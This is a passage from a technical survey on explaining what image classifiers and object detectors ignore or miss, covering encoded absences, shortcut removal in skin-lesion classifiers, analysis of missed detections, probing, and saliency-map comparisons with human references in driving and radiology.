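
$$S_{\text{no green}} = R - 30G, \qquad S_{\text{green}} = -R + 30G$$

For an image with ten coloured pixels that each contribute 1 to *R*, and no green pixel, the "no green" output is 10. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each coloured pixel a score of 1 and everything else 0. A reader of the map would conclude that the network recognizes this class by its red and blue pixels, although both classes have the same number of them.

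Adding a green pixel with a value of 1 lowers the "no green" output to −20. Its map, which is now a non-target map, still gives each of the other coloured pixels 1 but gives the green pixel −30. Minimization leads to the same answer, since the patch with the lowest activation contains green. In the network that Hesse and colleagues trained, inserting a green pixel lowered the average "no green" output from 0.22 to −0.11.

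The non-target map for the "green" output gives the red and blue pixels negative scores, so by the definition this output encodes the absence of red and blue. Those colours carry no information about the class, which shows that an encoded absence is not always useful evidence.

The encoding of an absence is also a property of a particular output, not of the network's decisions. Adding 30*G* to both outputs, as in Srinivas and Fleuret's objection to logit gradients, changes no decision. But the "no green" output becomes *R* and the "green" output becomes −*R* + 60*G*, so the "no green" output no longer encodes any absence.

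### Patches in ImageNet photographs

To look for encoded absences in ordinary classifiers, Hesse and colleagues took each channel in the last layer before the classification step and found the 100 ImageNet photographs that activated it most. They pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each photograph and measured the activation again. The patches were crops from other photographs, chosen at random or because they activated the channel most or least.

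| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The numbers are averages over channels and cannot be compared between networks. For the vision transformer, they are based on the lowest activation anywhere in the image, because the activity it uses for classification hardly responded to a patch in the corner.

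Pasting in a random patch disturbs the picture about as much as pasting in a selected one, so this disturbance explains only a small part of the drop in VGG19 and ResNet-50. The effect is weaker in the transformer, ViT-B/16. Compared with random patches, the least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16.

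These counts are less surprising than they seem, because almost any neuron with some negative weights will have an input that lowers its activation, and the researchers picked the patches for having that effect. They also measured ResNet-50's activations before later steps that include a ReLU, so some of the drop may not reach the output.

Hesse and colleagues also tested the effect on ResNet-50's predictions. For each correctly classified photograph, they found the most important channel, took the eight patches that activated it least, and pasted them along the border. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, against 8% with random patches. But a patch that shows part of another animal is also evidence for that animal. When the patches could only lower activations, the prediction changed in 8.2% of cases, against 3.5% with random patches. This modest effect is a better estimate of what suppression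 does by itself, though a conservative one, because the patches targeted only one channel per image.

The examples suggest that networks use absences to separate similar classes. A channel that responds to parts of a Border Collie had some of its lowest activations on patches showing a Leonberger, another dog breed. The paper's illustrations show three patches per channel, hand-picked from the eight least activating because they share a theme. Some of the full sets of eight were more mixed.

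### Coloured patches and skin cancer

Encoded absences matter in practice when someone tries to remove a spurious cue. One such cue is the coloured patches, used to calibrate colour, that appear in a public collection of skin photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) reports patches in 8,973 of 19,298 pictures of benign lesions and in none of 2,506 pictures of malignant ones. When the researchers trained a standard classifier on these pictures and then pasted patches beside malignant lesions in the test set, the share of cancers it detected fell from 89% to 19%.

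A common remedy adds a penalty to the training loss for saliency scores inside the coloured patch, which pushes the network to base its answer on something else. The penalty usually covers only the map for the correct class. In the ISIC pictures, only benign lesions have patches, so the penalty applies to the benign logit but not the malignant logit.

The network can then keep the shortcut by moving it to the malignant logit. Suppose the patch used to add 4 to the benign logit. If it subtracts 4 from the malignant logit instead, the difference between the logits and the diagnosis stay the same, but the penalized map is dark over the patch. The malignant logit is now 4 higher when the patch is absent than when it is present.

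Hesse and colleagues tested this on a balanced selection of ISIC pictures, with an artificial coloured patch in every benign training image and in no malignant one. They compared a network with no penalty, one with the usual penalty, and one whose loss penalized the scores of both logits inside the patch:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{BCE}+\lambda\left(\frac{|A_{\text{benign}}\,P|}{|P|}+\frac{|A_{\text{malignant}}\,P|}{|P|}\right)$$

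BCE is the ordinary classification loss, *A* is the Integrated Gradients map for a logit, *P* marks the pixels of the coloured patch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual penalty has only the benign term, with double weight. The table gives accuracy averaged over five training runs. In the test with reversed patches, only the malignant pictures have coloured patches.

| Penalty during training | Patches as in training | No patches | Patches reversed | Malignant pictures with patches |
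|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Benign logit only | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Both logits | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

The second network still misdiagnosed 83% of the malignant lesions that had a patch next to them, although testing it only on pictures without patches would suggest that the problem was nearly solved. Penalizing both logits helped considerably, and on pictures without patches the resulting network matched the 0.81 of a network trained without the cue. Hesse and colleagues take this match as a sign that they removed the bias, but the last two columns do not support such a strong conclusion. The network recognized 88% of malignant lesions without a coloured patch but only 43% with one. Its accuracy of 0.59 on two equally common classes is not far above guessing.

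The advantage remained when only half of the training images had the bias, with accuracies of 0.41, 0.46 and 0.64 on reversed patches. For a vision transformer, the accuracies were 0.16, 0.56 and 0.60, so most of its gain came from the usual penalty.

Nauta and colleagues replaced every coloured patch in the training pictures with generated skin and retrained the classifier. The retrained classifier had never seen a patch in an ISIC picture, but pasting patches beside malignant lesions still lowered the share of cancers it detected from 84% to 51%. Covering the same areas with generated skin had little effect, so the patches themselves caused the drop. By the definition, this classifier's malignant output encodes the absence of coloured patches, although the training pictures could not have taught it to treat that absence as a sign of cancer. Nauta and colleagues suspect that it reacted unpredictably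 to something unfamiliar.

### Cost, noise and scope

Non-target attribution requires more maps than ordinary attribution. It roughly doubled the computation in the skin experiment, and a full set for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, would require a thousand maps per image. Hesse and colleagues suggest first using minimization to find a few candidate images, then computing maps only for those. In ResNet-50, the total of negative scores averaged 178 on such images and 112 on random images.

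The figure for random images is high partly because Integrated Gradients is noisy and partly because those images may also contain inhibiting features. Likewise, malignant skin pictures without a coloured patch already had an average negative total of 927, which rose to 1,469 when the researchers inserted one. A negative region on a single map therefore justifies running an experiment but does not prove that the model encodes a feature's absence.

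The experiments also only approximate the definition, which requires changing one feature and keeping everything else the same. Pasting a patch into a corner covers whatever was there and creates sharp edges. In the green-pixel network and the skin network, pasted patches and more careful insertions lowered the output by similar amounts, but both cases involve small, separate objects. The same may not hold for a pedestrian in a street, who casts a shadow and hides part of the scene.

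Hesse and colleagues tested only image classifiers, apart from a small hand-built motion detector, but language models show signs of similar mechanisms. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, Anthropic researchers found that the company's model Claude has a default circuit for declining to answer, which is inhibited when the model recognizes a familiar name. Declining thus depends partly on the absence of a familiar name. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) studied neurons whose activation functions, unlike a ReLU, let some negative values through. Setting only the negative values of certain neurons to zero sharply reduced language models' scores on grammar tests, so a method that examines only strong positive activations would miss part of the computation.

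### Features the model never learned to use

Both of Hesse and colleagues' methods find features that affect the output when they appear, so neither reveals a feature that the network ignores. For the network *S* = 3*r*, minimization might return walls, parked lorries and other things that block the view of open road. The results would not include pedestrians or show that they were missing. A reader would have to know already that pedestrians belong there, which again requires a reference map.

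Minimization can also miss features when it searches patches of existing photographs, as in the ImageNet experiments. If the collection contains no wheelchair users, none can appear among the least activating patches, even if the network would respond to one.

Non-target attribution is more useful once somebody has named the feature. An engineer who suspects that a network ignores pedestrians can compute the map for "keep going" on frames that contain pedestrians and check whether they get negative scores. A score of zero would support the suspicion, though saturation or cancellation can hide a real effect. Inserting a pedestrian into a frame and running the network again is more direct, and auditors of driving systems do something similar. Neither check covers missed detections well, because a detector that misses a pedestrian produces no box score to explain.

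The skin classifier trained without a penalty classified 96% of the benign lesions as malignant in pictures without coloured patches, so it had learned very little about the lesions themselves. The maps for its two logits can reveal that it relied on the coloured patch, but not which signs of cancer it should have learned to use instead.

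## Explaining objects that a detector missed

Suppose a detector reports two cars and a cyclist but misses a pedestrian. An engineer can compute a saliency map for each of the three detections, but the detector has produced no box or score from which to compute one for the pedestrian.

Most detectors generate hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes, called proposals, and discard those with low confidence. Many then apply non-maximum suppression, which deletes any box that overlaps heavily with a more confident box of the same class. The discarded boxes or the network's internal activity may still contain traces of a missed pedestrian.

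### Specifying the detection that should have occurred

D-RISE, from Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, adapts RISE's random masks to detectors. An auditor writes down the detection that should have occurred: a box *L_t* around the pedestrian, and class probabilities *P_t* of 1 for "person" and 0 for everything else. The method then runs the detector on thousands of randomly masked copies of the picture and compares every proposal *j* with this target:

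$$s(t,j)=\mathrm{IoU}(L_t,L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert}\cdot O_j$$

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The middle factor measures how similar the class probabilities are. *O_j* is the objectness, the detector's estimate of the probability that the box contains an object of any kind, and D-RISE omits it for detectors that don't compute one. D-RISE weights each mask by the similarity of its best proposal, then sums the weighted masks to produce the map. Petsiuk and colleagues mostly used 5,000 masks on a 16-by-16 grid with each cell visible half the time, which took 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN.

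Suppose that under one mask, the best proposal for a missed pedestrian has an IoU of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.1. The mask's weight is their product, 0.072. If another mask hides the pedestrian's legs and the objectness drops to 0.02, the weight drops to about 0.014. Neither proposal would pass a normal confidence threshold, but the difference in weight makes the legs brighter on the map.

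In one of the paper's photographs, the detector misses a backpack, but the saliency map is bright on its straps. Petsiuk and colleagues infer that the detector treats the straps as evidence for a backpack and that the failure probably occurred later, for example in non-maximum suppression. If no relevant region had been bright, they would have suspected that the detector had never learned the necessary features.

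"Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps" tested D-RISE on a known cue by training YOLOv3 on photographs with a dot at one corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box. When a dot placed elsewhere made the detector report a hydrant that wasn't there, the saliency map highlighted the dot. D-RISE can therefore find a cue that a detector uses. The experiment did not include an object that the detector had never learned, so it doesn't test the paper's inference from an empty map.

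Even a map with a clear bright region can mislead, because the best-matching proposal may belong to another object. Suppose a detected pedestrian stands beside the missed one, and the detected pedestrian's proposal has an IoU of 0.3 with the target box. If its class similarity is 1 and its objectness is 0.95, it scores 0.285, far above the 0.072 of the missed pedestrian's own proposal. The map then mostly shows what supports detecting the neighbour. As with leaky gradients, a second map of the same scene without the missed pedestrian would reveal this.

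### Other reasons for an empty map

As with RISE, an empty D-RISE map is flat rather than black, and its pixels differ only because of sampling noise. Rescaling the map for display can turn this noise into speckles that look like findings.

A flat map can have causes other than unlearned features. *BSED* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2023) found that D-RISE maps change with the proportion of the picture that stays visible, and that hiding half of it gives unusable maps for some objects. When the masks make an object too difficult to detect, nearly all the weights are low and carry little information. This finding is for objects that the detector had reported, and the problem is likely to be worse for an object that it misses with nothing hidden.

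Black masks over dark clothing can also flatten the map, as they can in RISE. The list of boxes that D-RISE receives can have the same effect. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes the original method as considering only high-confidence boxes, but lets it use all boxes in its comparison. If the software passes on only the boxes above the threshold, a missed object that stands alone may get a weight of zero under every mask, even if the detector nearly reported it.

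Detectors also miss objects they have learned to recognize. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) shows a detector that finds a cyclist in a series of video frames but misses the cyclist in one frame in the middle. Blur or an obstruction causes some of these misses. Others come from the anchors, a fixed grid of starting boxes that the detector adjusts to fit objects. As an object moves, the best anchor for it changes, and at that moment the object's score can drop sharply.

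An empty saliency map is evidence about only one frame and one way of masking it. Running the detector on many clear pictures of wheelchair users is a better way to find out whether it has learned to recognize them.

### What counted against the detection

A D-RISE map has no negative scores, so it can't show that part of the scene made the detector less likely to report the pedestrian. Kuroki and Yamasaki's method, BSED, approximates Shapley values, which can be negative. For each patch of the picture, it compares the average similarity to the target when the patch is visible with the average when it is hidden. It does this with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the picture visible, and averages the four differences. A patch with no influence now has an expected score of zero.

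In one example, the small detector YOLOv5s missed a person, and the map was negative over parts of the background. After Kuroki and Yamasaki masked a few of the most negative pixels, the detector found the person. It had evidently learned enough to recognize this person, but something in the background had interfered.

The scores are rough. They should add up to the similarity for the whole picture, which lies between 0 and 1, but on COCO photographs the sum was off by 0.18 on average. An error that large makes it impossible to tell whether a small total over a pedestrian is really zero. BSED also took 174 seconds for a picture that D-RISE processed in 47.

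Chen and colleagues did a similar experiment on many more missed objects. Their method, Visual Precision Search, cuts a picture into 100 regions and adds them one at a time to an empty image. At each step it chooses the region that most helps produce the target detection when shown and most weakens it when removed from the full picture. They tried this on Grounding DINO, a transformer-based detector that detects objects named in a text prompt, and counted how often showing only selected regions made it detect an object it had missed.

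| Method that selected the regions | Missed objects recovered, COCO | Missed objects recovered, rare classes in LVIS |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Precision Search | 41.3% | 30.2% |
| D-RISE | 26.9% | 18.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| ODAM (based on Grad-CAM) | 13.8% | 4.7% |

For about two fifths of the missed COCO objects, the image contained enough information for the detector to find the object once other regions were removed. A recovered detection is stronger evidence of this than a bright patch on a saliency map.

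This is not conclusive, though, because ordering 100 regions this way means trying 5,050 combinations and keeping the ones that favour the target, and a search of that size might also produce detections of objects that aren't there. Running the same search for pedestrians on images of empty roads would show how often this happens. The objects that the search failed to recover are even harder to interpret, since dividing the image differently might have recovered them.

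### Gradients for a nearby box

Petsiuk and colleagues write that gradient-based methods cannot explain a missed object because they have no starting point. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) provides one by taking the raw output box closest to the missed object before the detector discards it. The method can then compute a gradient for the box's class score or any of its coordinates.

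The detector SSD512 missed a person in a boat. The nearest box scored highest for "background" and second highest for "person", and the saliency map highlighted the whole person and part of the boat. EfficientDet-D0 missed a motorcycle. The nearest box had a confidence of 0.13 for "motorcycle", below the threshold of 0.5, and the saliency map highlighted the tank and throttle.

Here the score is more informative than the saliency map. A confidence of 0.13 shows directly that the detector had some evidence for a motorcycle, but not enough. A bright outline in the map may instead come from the saliency method itself, as the randomization tests showed for Guided Backpropagation, one of the methods in this toolkit. The approach also needs a box close to the object, which a detector may not have produced.

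### Five ways to lose an object

One can also inspect a detector's boxes at each stage, without drawing a map, to see where the object disappeared. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) does this for two detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. In Faster R-CNN, a first network proposes about 1,000 regions, and later parts adjust each region's box and classify it. RetinaNet has no separate proposal network and treats every anchor as a proposal, so it has 163,206 proposals for an image of 640 by 480 pixels.

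Call a box well placed if its IoU with the missed object is at least 0.5. The algorithm assigns each miss to the first description that fits:

1. **Suppression by a worse box.** A well-placed box had a score of at least 0.3 for the correct class, but non-maximum suppression deleted it in favour of a more confident box in a worse position.
2. **Confusion with another class.** A well-placed box had a score of at least 0.3, but only for a wrong class.
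3. **Confusion with background.** There were well-placed boxes, but none reached 0.3 for any class.
4. **Box regression.** No final box was well placed, although a proposal had been, so the adjustment moved it away from the object.
5. **Proposal failure.** No proposal was well placed to begin with.

On COCO, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of 36,335 objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. Miller and colleagues also used ExDark, a collection of photographs taken in low light. The causes were as follows, as shares of each detector's misses:

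| Cause | Faster R-CNN, COCO | RetinaNet, COCO | Faster R-CNN, ExDark | RetinaNet, ExDark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression by a worse box | 7.1% | 6.6% | 13.6% | 12.7% |
| Confusion with another class | 12.2% | 9.5% | 23.0% | 20.4% |
| Confusion with background | 58.2% | 77.9% | 54.0% | 66.9% |
| Box regression | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Proposal failure | 20.0% | 5.9% | 7.1% | 0.0% |

When the detector missed an object, it usually had a box in the right place but classified the contents as background. TIDE, an existing tool that sorts errors by comparing only the final detections with the correct ones, put about 40% of the COCO misses in categories involving a badly placed box. But the part of the detector that adjusts boxes caused at most 2.5% of the misses. Often the detector had produced a well-placed box, and the classifier scored it too low.

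The causes of misses changed when the images came from robots. In one dataset, a person turned books, bottles and cups in front of a humanoid robot, and confusion with another class rose to about 56% of misses for Faster R-CNN and 64% for RetinaNet. Miller and colleagues suspect that the training images included too few unusual viewpoints. In images from robots exploring underground, confusion with background accounted for 83% and 95% of the two detectors' misses, respectively. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a detector will fail on the road for the same reasons as on a benchmark.

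*SparseVoxelDet* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a very different detector, which finds drones using a camera that records changes in brightness. Of the detector's 15,215 misses, 67.6% had a correctly placed box whose score was too low, and only 2.0% had no overlapping candidate.

This kind of analysis identifies the component where the detector lost the object, which is not always the one that caused the miss. Miller and colleagues leave out the backbone, the early layers that extract features from the image, because it does not place or classify boxes. If the backbone barely responds to a pedestrian in dark clothing, the classifier will label the box as background, and the algorithm will attribute the miss to the classifier. The largest category, classifier misses, therefore includes both pedestrians the network failed to represent and pedestrians it represented but then misclassified.

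### Testing for information the detector does not use

Probing can help separate these cases. A researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, on the detector's internal activity *h* at places in many pictures where labels show whether a pedestrian is present. A linear probe computes *w·h + b* and classifies a place as "pedestrian" if the result is positive. The researcher then applies the probe to pedestrians the detector missed. If the probe finds them much more often than it raises false alarms, the activity contains information indicating a pedestrian.

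To find out whether the detector uses that information, one can erase it, as *Amnesic Probing* did in language models, by subtracting the part of the activity that lies along *w*:

$$h' = h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

A new probe may still find pedestrians along another direction, so the researcher keeps removing directions until no linear probe succeeds, then runs the rest of the network on what is left. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists four conditions for concluding that a network uses a piece of information. The network must contain the information and perform worse without it. Performance must also drop more than it does when the same amount of random information is removed, and it must return close to its original level when the information is put back.

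These conditions need adapting for a missed object, because the pedestrian is already absent from the detections and removing information cannot make the final result worse. One should instead measure the raw "person" score of the boxes around the pedestrian. If the probe finds the pedestrian and removal leaves that score unchanged, the detector represents the pedestrian but apparently doesn't use this information. If the score falls, the detector does use the information, but it was too weak or other evidence outweighed it. Redundancy can hide an effect here too, because information that a linear probe cannot read may survive the removal.

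One can also strengthen the signal by raising *w·h* for the missed pedestrian to its usual level for pedestrians the detector finds, then running the remaining layers. If the detector now reports a person, the later layers can use the signal, and the detector missed the pedestrian because the earlier layers produced too little of it. If the detector still misses the pedestrian, the later layers probably don't use that direction, even if the probe is accurate.

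Probing is thus most useful for choosing what to intervene on, a role that *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes for descriptive methods in general. Much of the work on distinguishing information a model uses from information it merely contains, such as *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), concerns language models. In a detector, the activations cover a grid of locations, and researchers have to decide which ones belong to the pedestrian. Activations at those locations may also reflect the surroundings, so a probe can learn to recognize zebra crossings instead of people. Testing the probe on empty crossings would reveal this.

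### Transformer detectors

Miller and colleagues left transformer-based detectors to future work, and their five causes don't carry over directly. The Detection Transformer (DETR) has no anchors or non-maximum suppression. A convolutional backbone and an encoder process the image, and a decoder then updates a fixed set of vectors called object queries. Each query produces one box with class probabilities, and for most queries the most probable class is "background".

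During training, an algorithm pairs each labelled object with exactly one query and penalizes unmatched queries unless they predict "background". *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (Park, Sobolewski and Azizan, 2024) shows that the best strategy under this rule is to give one prediction per object a realistic confidence and push the confidence of the rest towards zero. In practice, the suppressed predictions often still have accurate boxes.

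This is a problem for explaining the nearest box. In DETR, the box that fits a missed pedestrian best may come from a query that would have scored near zero even if the detector had found the pedestrian, so neither its low score nor its accurate box shows how close the detector came to recognizing them. It is better to look at every query whose box overlaps the pedestrian, starting with the one that has the highest "person" score. Park and colleagues also found that when DETR is uncertain, the gap between the main prediction and the others shrinks. Several weak "person" scores around the same spot may therefore be a better sign of a near miss than any single box.

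To look for missed objects inside DETR, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, trained a separate network to reverse each of its stages. This let them reconstruct the image from the output of the backbone, the encoder, the decoder or the final predictions. In their examples, a missed bicycle and some missed potted plants begin to fade in the reconstructions from the backbone and encoder and are gone in those from the decoder. They also judged 100 randomly chosen misses by eye. The object visibly faded in 92, did not fade in 2, and the reconstruction was too unclear to tell in 6.

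The disappearance at the end adds little to the fact that the object was missed, since the final predictions contain little about an object that no query detects. The early stages are more informative. Many missed objects were still visible there, which suggests that DETR often encodes the object before losing it. But the count covers only errors, so it doesn't show how often detected objects fade in a similar way.

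A reconstruction can also misrepresent the activity. When Rathjens and colleagues replaced a fifth of the activity vectors with noise, the reversing networks filled the gaps with plausible content. They could equally leave out a faint object that a probe would find. But one of their checks supports the method. Reconstructions of recoloured objects drifted back to typical colours, so that a blue bus became red, which suggested that DETR relies little on colour. A second test confirmed this, as recolouring whole pictures did not reduce DETR's accuracy.

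More recent tools for these detectors still tend to start from a successful detection. *EIVE* (2026) builds a saliency map for each detected object from the attention between that object's query and the parts of the picture. A missed object has no such query, so an auditor would have to choose one, which Park and colleagues' results imply would be difficult.

### The auditor has to know what was missed

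For all these methods, someone must first identify the missed object. D-RISE, BSED and Visual Precision Search need its box and class, and the gradient approach needs its position to find the nearest box. The five causes come from comparing a detector's boxes with labelled objects, and a probe learns from labels. Some alarms meant to warn of misses while a car is driving also depend on labels. *LFA* (2026), for example, learns from frames where the labels show a missed object.

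Dataset labels also omit objects. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) rechecked samples from four widely used datasets, COCO, Pascal VOC, KITTI and Cityscapes, and found considerably more omissions in the original labels than in its corrected ones. If a pedestrian is missing from both the labels and the detections, the frame counts as a success. When the training labels omit a person who is in the image, training also penalizes the detector for reporting that person.

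## Comparing a map with what the model should have used

If an engineer can say in advance what a network should use, software can search for what the network ignores. For each frame, the engineer prepares a reference map marking what matters, such as the pedestrian, the traffic light and the car ahead. Software then computes the network's saliency map for the same frame and lists the objects that rank high in the reference map but low in the saliency map. Saliency methods have their best chance of revealing omissions here, because the reference map marks what the network should use and a saliency map does not. The comparison can run over millions of frames, so people need to examine only the worst mismatches.

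One suitable measure is enrichment, which Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used on chest X-rays. It divides a region's share of the map's total score by the region's share of the image:

$$E=\frac{\sum_{u\in R}L(u)\,\big/\,\sum_{u\in\Omega}L(u)}{|R|\,/\,|\Omega|}$$

*L(u)* is the positive score at pixel *u*, *R* is the region and Ω is the whole image. A uniform map gives every region an enrichment of 1.

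The software has to score each object separately. Suppose the car ahead covers 9% of the frame and gets 45% of the total score, while a pedestrian covers 1% and gets 0.2%. Dividing each object's share of the score by its share of the frame gives enrichments of 5 and 0.2, so the pedestrian stands out as a possible omission. Pooling the two objects gives 45.2% of the score on 10% of the frame, an enrichment of about 4.5, which looks excellent and hides the problem. Checking only whether the brightest point lies on a marked object would hide it too.

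Low enrichment can mean that the network ignored the pedestrian, but saturation, cancellation or a dark coat can also cause it, so it is worth removing the pedestrian from the scene and running the network again.

### Where the reference can come from

The most obvious source is human gaze. Researchers record it with eye trackers in moving cars, or in a laboratory where several people watch the same driving video. Pal, Mondal and Christensen, in *Looking at the right stuff*, give four reasons why gaze is a poor guide to what a driver should attend to:

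- Drivers notice some things in peripheral vision without looking at them.
- They look away from an approaching car or pedestrian once they judge that it will not hit them.
- They look at billboards and brightly coloured buildings.
- They mostly look at the road straight ahead, so a model trained on their gaze learns to favour the centre and can miss people approaching from the side.

Billboards in the reference cause false alarms because the network doesn't need them. The other three problems are worse for finding what the network ignores, because they leave things it needs out of the reference. If the network ignores those things too, comparing its map with the reference won't reveal the omission.

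Radiologists' gaze has a similar central bias. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021), one radiologist's gaze resembled the average of the others only slightly more than it resembled the general tendency to look at the centre. The score was 0.028, where 0 means no difference.

Gaze also doesn't show what a person understood about the thing they looked at. In *Driver gaze behaviour when monitoring for road hazards*, Wee, Song and Wolfe study "looked-but-failed-to-see" errors, in which people miss a target despite looking directly at it. In *Interpretable Modeling of Driver Attention Shifts with a Vision-Language Model*, Hamid, Akbar and colleagues (2025) point out that a gaze heatmap doesn't explain which object the driver is monitoring or why it might matter. They trained a model on 80 expert-edited examples to describe gaze shifts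 in words.

A second source is object labels, weighted by risk. Pal and colleagues start with a gaze map and add the outlines of everything that an existing detector, Mask R-CNN, recognizes as relevant to driving. They train a network on these combined maps to predict where a driver should attend. Their full system, SAGE-Net, then adjusts the prediction *Y* using a depth map *D*, which amplifies nearby regions:

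$$Y' = Y\cdot D + Y$$

If the car is moving slowly and another network predicts that pedestrians are about to cross, SAGE-Net also multiplies the predicted map by *k* inside the pedestrians' boxes and divides it by *k* everywhere else. With *k* = 2, this quadruples the pedestrians' brightness relative to the rest of the scene.

Models trained on the combined maps outperformed gaze-only models in 49 of 56 comparisons. In one example, the gaze-only models highlighted the car ahead but missed a pedestrian crossing illegally, whom SAGE-Net highlighted.

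SAGE-Net could therefore supply a better reference than gaze, but it has limitations too. Both adjustments multiply the prediction, so they can't raise a pedestrian's predicted attention if it starts at zero. SAGE-Net switches off the pedestrian adjustment above a set speed, when a collision would do the most harm. The labels treat a bench or a parking meter like a person, and they contain only what Mask R-CNN detects. If the driving network learned from similar photographs, it may miss the same people as Mask R-CNN. SAGE-Net also predicts where attention should go without analyzing any driving network, so an auditor would still need a saliency map of the network under test.

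### An alarm based on normal driving

The third source is a record of the network's own saliency maps from when it drove well. Any later departure from them counts as a warning, so no human has to judge individual scenes. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) builds such an alarm for DAVE-2, a convolutional network that turns a camera image into a steering angle.

ThirdEye computes a SmoothGrad map for each frame and reduces it to one of three numbers: the map's average brightness, the average change in brightness since the previous frame, or the error when an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving reconstructs the map. It then takes the mean or maximum of that number over a short window and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. Stocco and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of windows in normal driving would trigger a false alarm, which is about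 three a minute with the one-second windows in their tests.

ThirdEye was tested in the Udacity driving simulator on a network trained to drive in sunshine. In 51 laps, the simulator added darkness, rain, snow or fog. Another 20 laps took place in sunshine, but with versions of the network deliberately given faults, such as wrong training labels. The laps produced 349 failures, mostly from the faulty networks. ThirdEye was compared with SelfOracle, an earlier alarm that applies an autoencoder to the camera images and does not use the network's internal workings.

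The table shows results using the maximum over each window, averaged over the types of test and over warnings one, two and three seconds before the failure. F3 combines the other two columns and gives more weight to catching failures than to avoiding false alarms.

| Alarm | Failures predicted | Alarms that were correct | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, average brightness | 89% | 55% | 83% |
| ThirdEye, change in brightness | 99% | 44% | 85% |
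| ThirdEye, rebuilding error | 96% | 44% | 85% |
| SelfOracle | 86% | 31% | 57% |

ThirdEye clearly did better than SelfOracle, although more than half of the alarms from its two best versions were false. With the mean instead of the maximum, the share of failures that the change in brightness predicted fell to 67%. The saliency maps evidently helped predict when this network was about to drive off the road.

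These measures were much less informative about what the network had failed to use. Average brightness, like the histograms in Efficient MPRT, contains no information about location. The change in brightness has the same limitation, because the paper defines it as the average of the differences between corresponding pixels in two maps, which equals the difference between the two maps' averages. Only the rebuilding error can depend on where the bright areas are.

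A more basic difficulty is that a network's normal behaviour may be wrong. If a network has ignored pedestrians since it was trained, its normal maps may always be dark over them, so another map that is dark over a pedestrian will not raise an alarm. Stocco and colleagues did not face this problem when they tested damaged networks, because they set the threshold using laps by the undamaged network. A manufacturer whose only network is faulty has no sound network to calibrate against. The task in these tests was also only to keep to the road, so none of the failures involved overlooking a pedestrian.

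### Radiologists' markings

Better references exist in medicine, because a radiologist can outline the part of an X-ray that shows disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared saliency maps with such outlines. It covered seven methods and ten conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. A separate group of radiologists marked the same images. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) describes this as setting a ceiling on performance, since even experts do not agree perfectly.

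The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small findings and complicated shapes, and Grad-CAM located findings better when the model was more confident. Both patterns make it less useful for finding what a model overlooks. For example, a distant pedestrian is small, and a network that overlooks one will probably have low confidence that anyone is there.

Chapagai and colleagues used 520 findings from this benchmark to test two newer classifiers, a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer, while the point chosen by radiologists did so for 88.8%. Results also depended on the condition. The convolutional network's rate was 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied the training data, but 5.3%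 for thickening of the lung lining in X-rays from Hanoi.

They then tested whether an implausible map predicts a wrong diagnosis. Each network made 303,768 decisions on X-rays from the training hospital, Stanford and Hanoi. For each decision, the researchers computed the map's enrichment in the chest. They also computed the margin, which is the distance between the network's score and its threshold for reporting a finding. They rated each measure as a warning signal by the probability that it has a higher value for a correct decision than for a wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless signal.

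For findings that the convolutional network reported, enrichment scored 0.484 at the training hospital, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The margin scored 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685. Adding enrichment to a confidence-based detector improved its score by at most 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse. Concentrated maps were slightly more common among wrong reports at the training hospital, but more common among correct ones in Hanoi.

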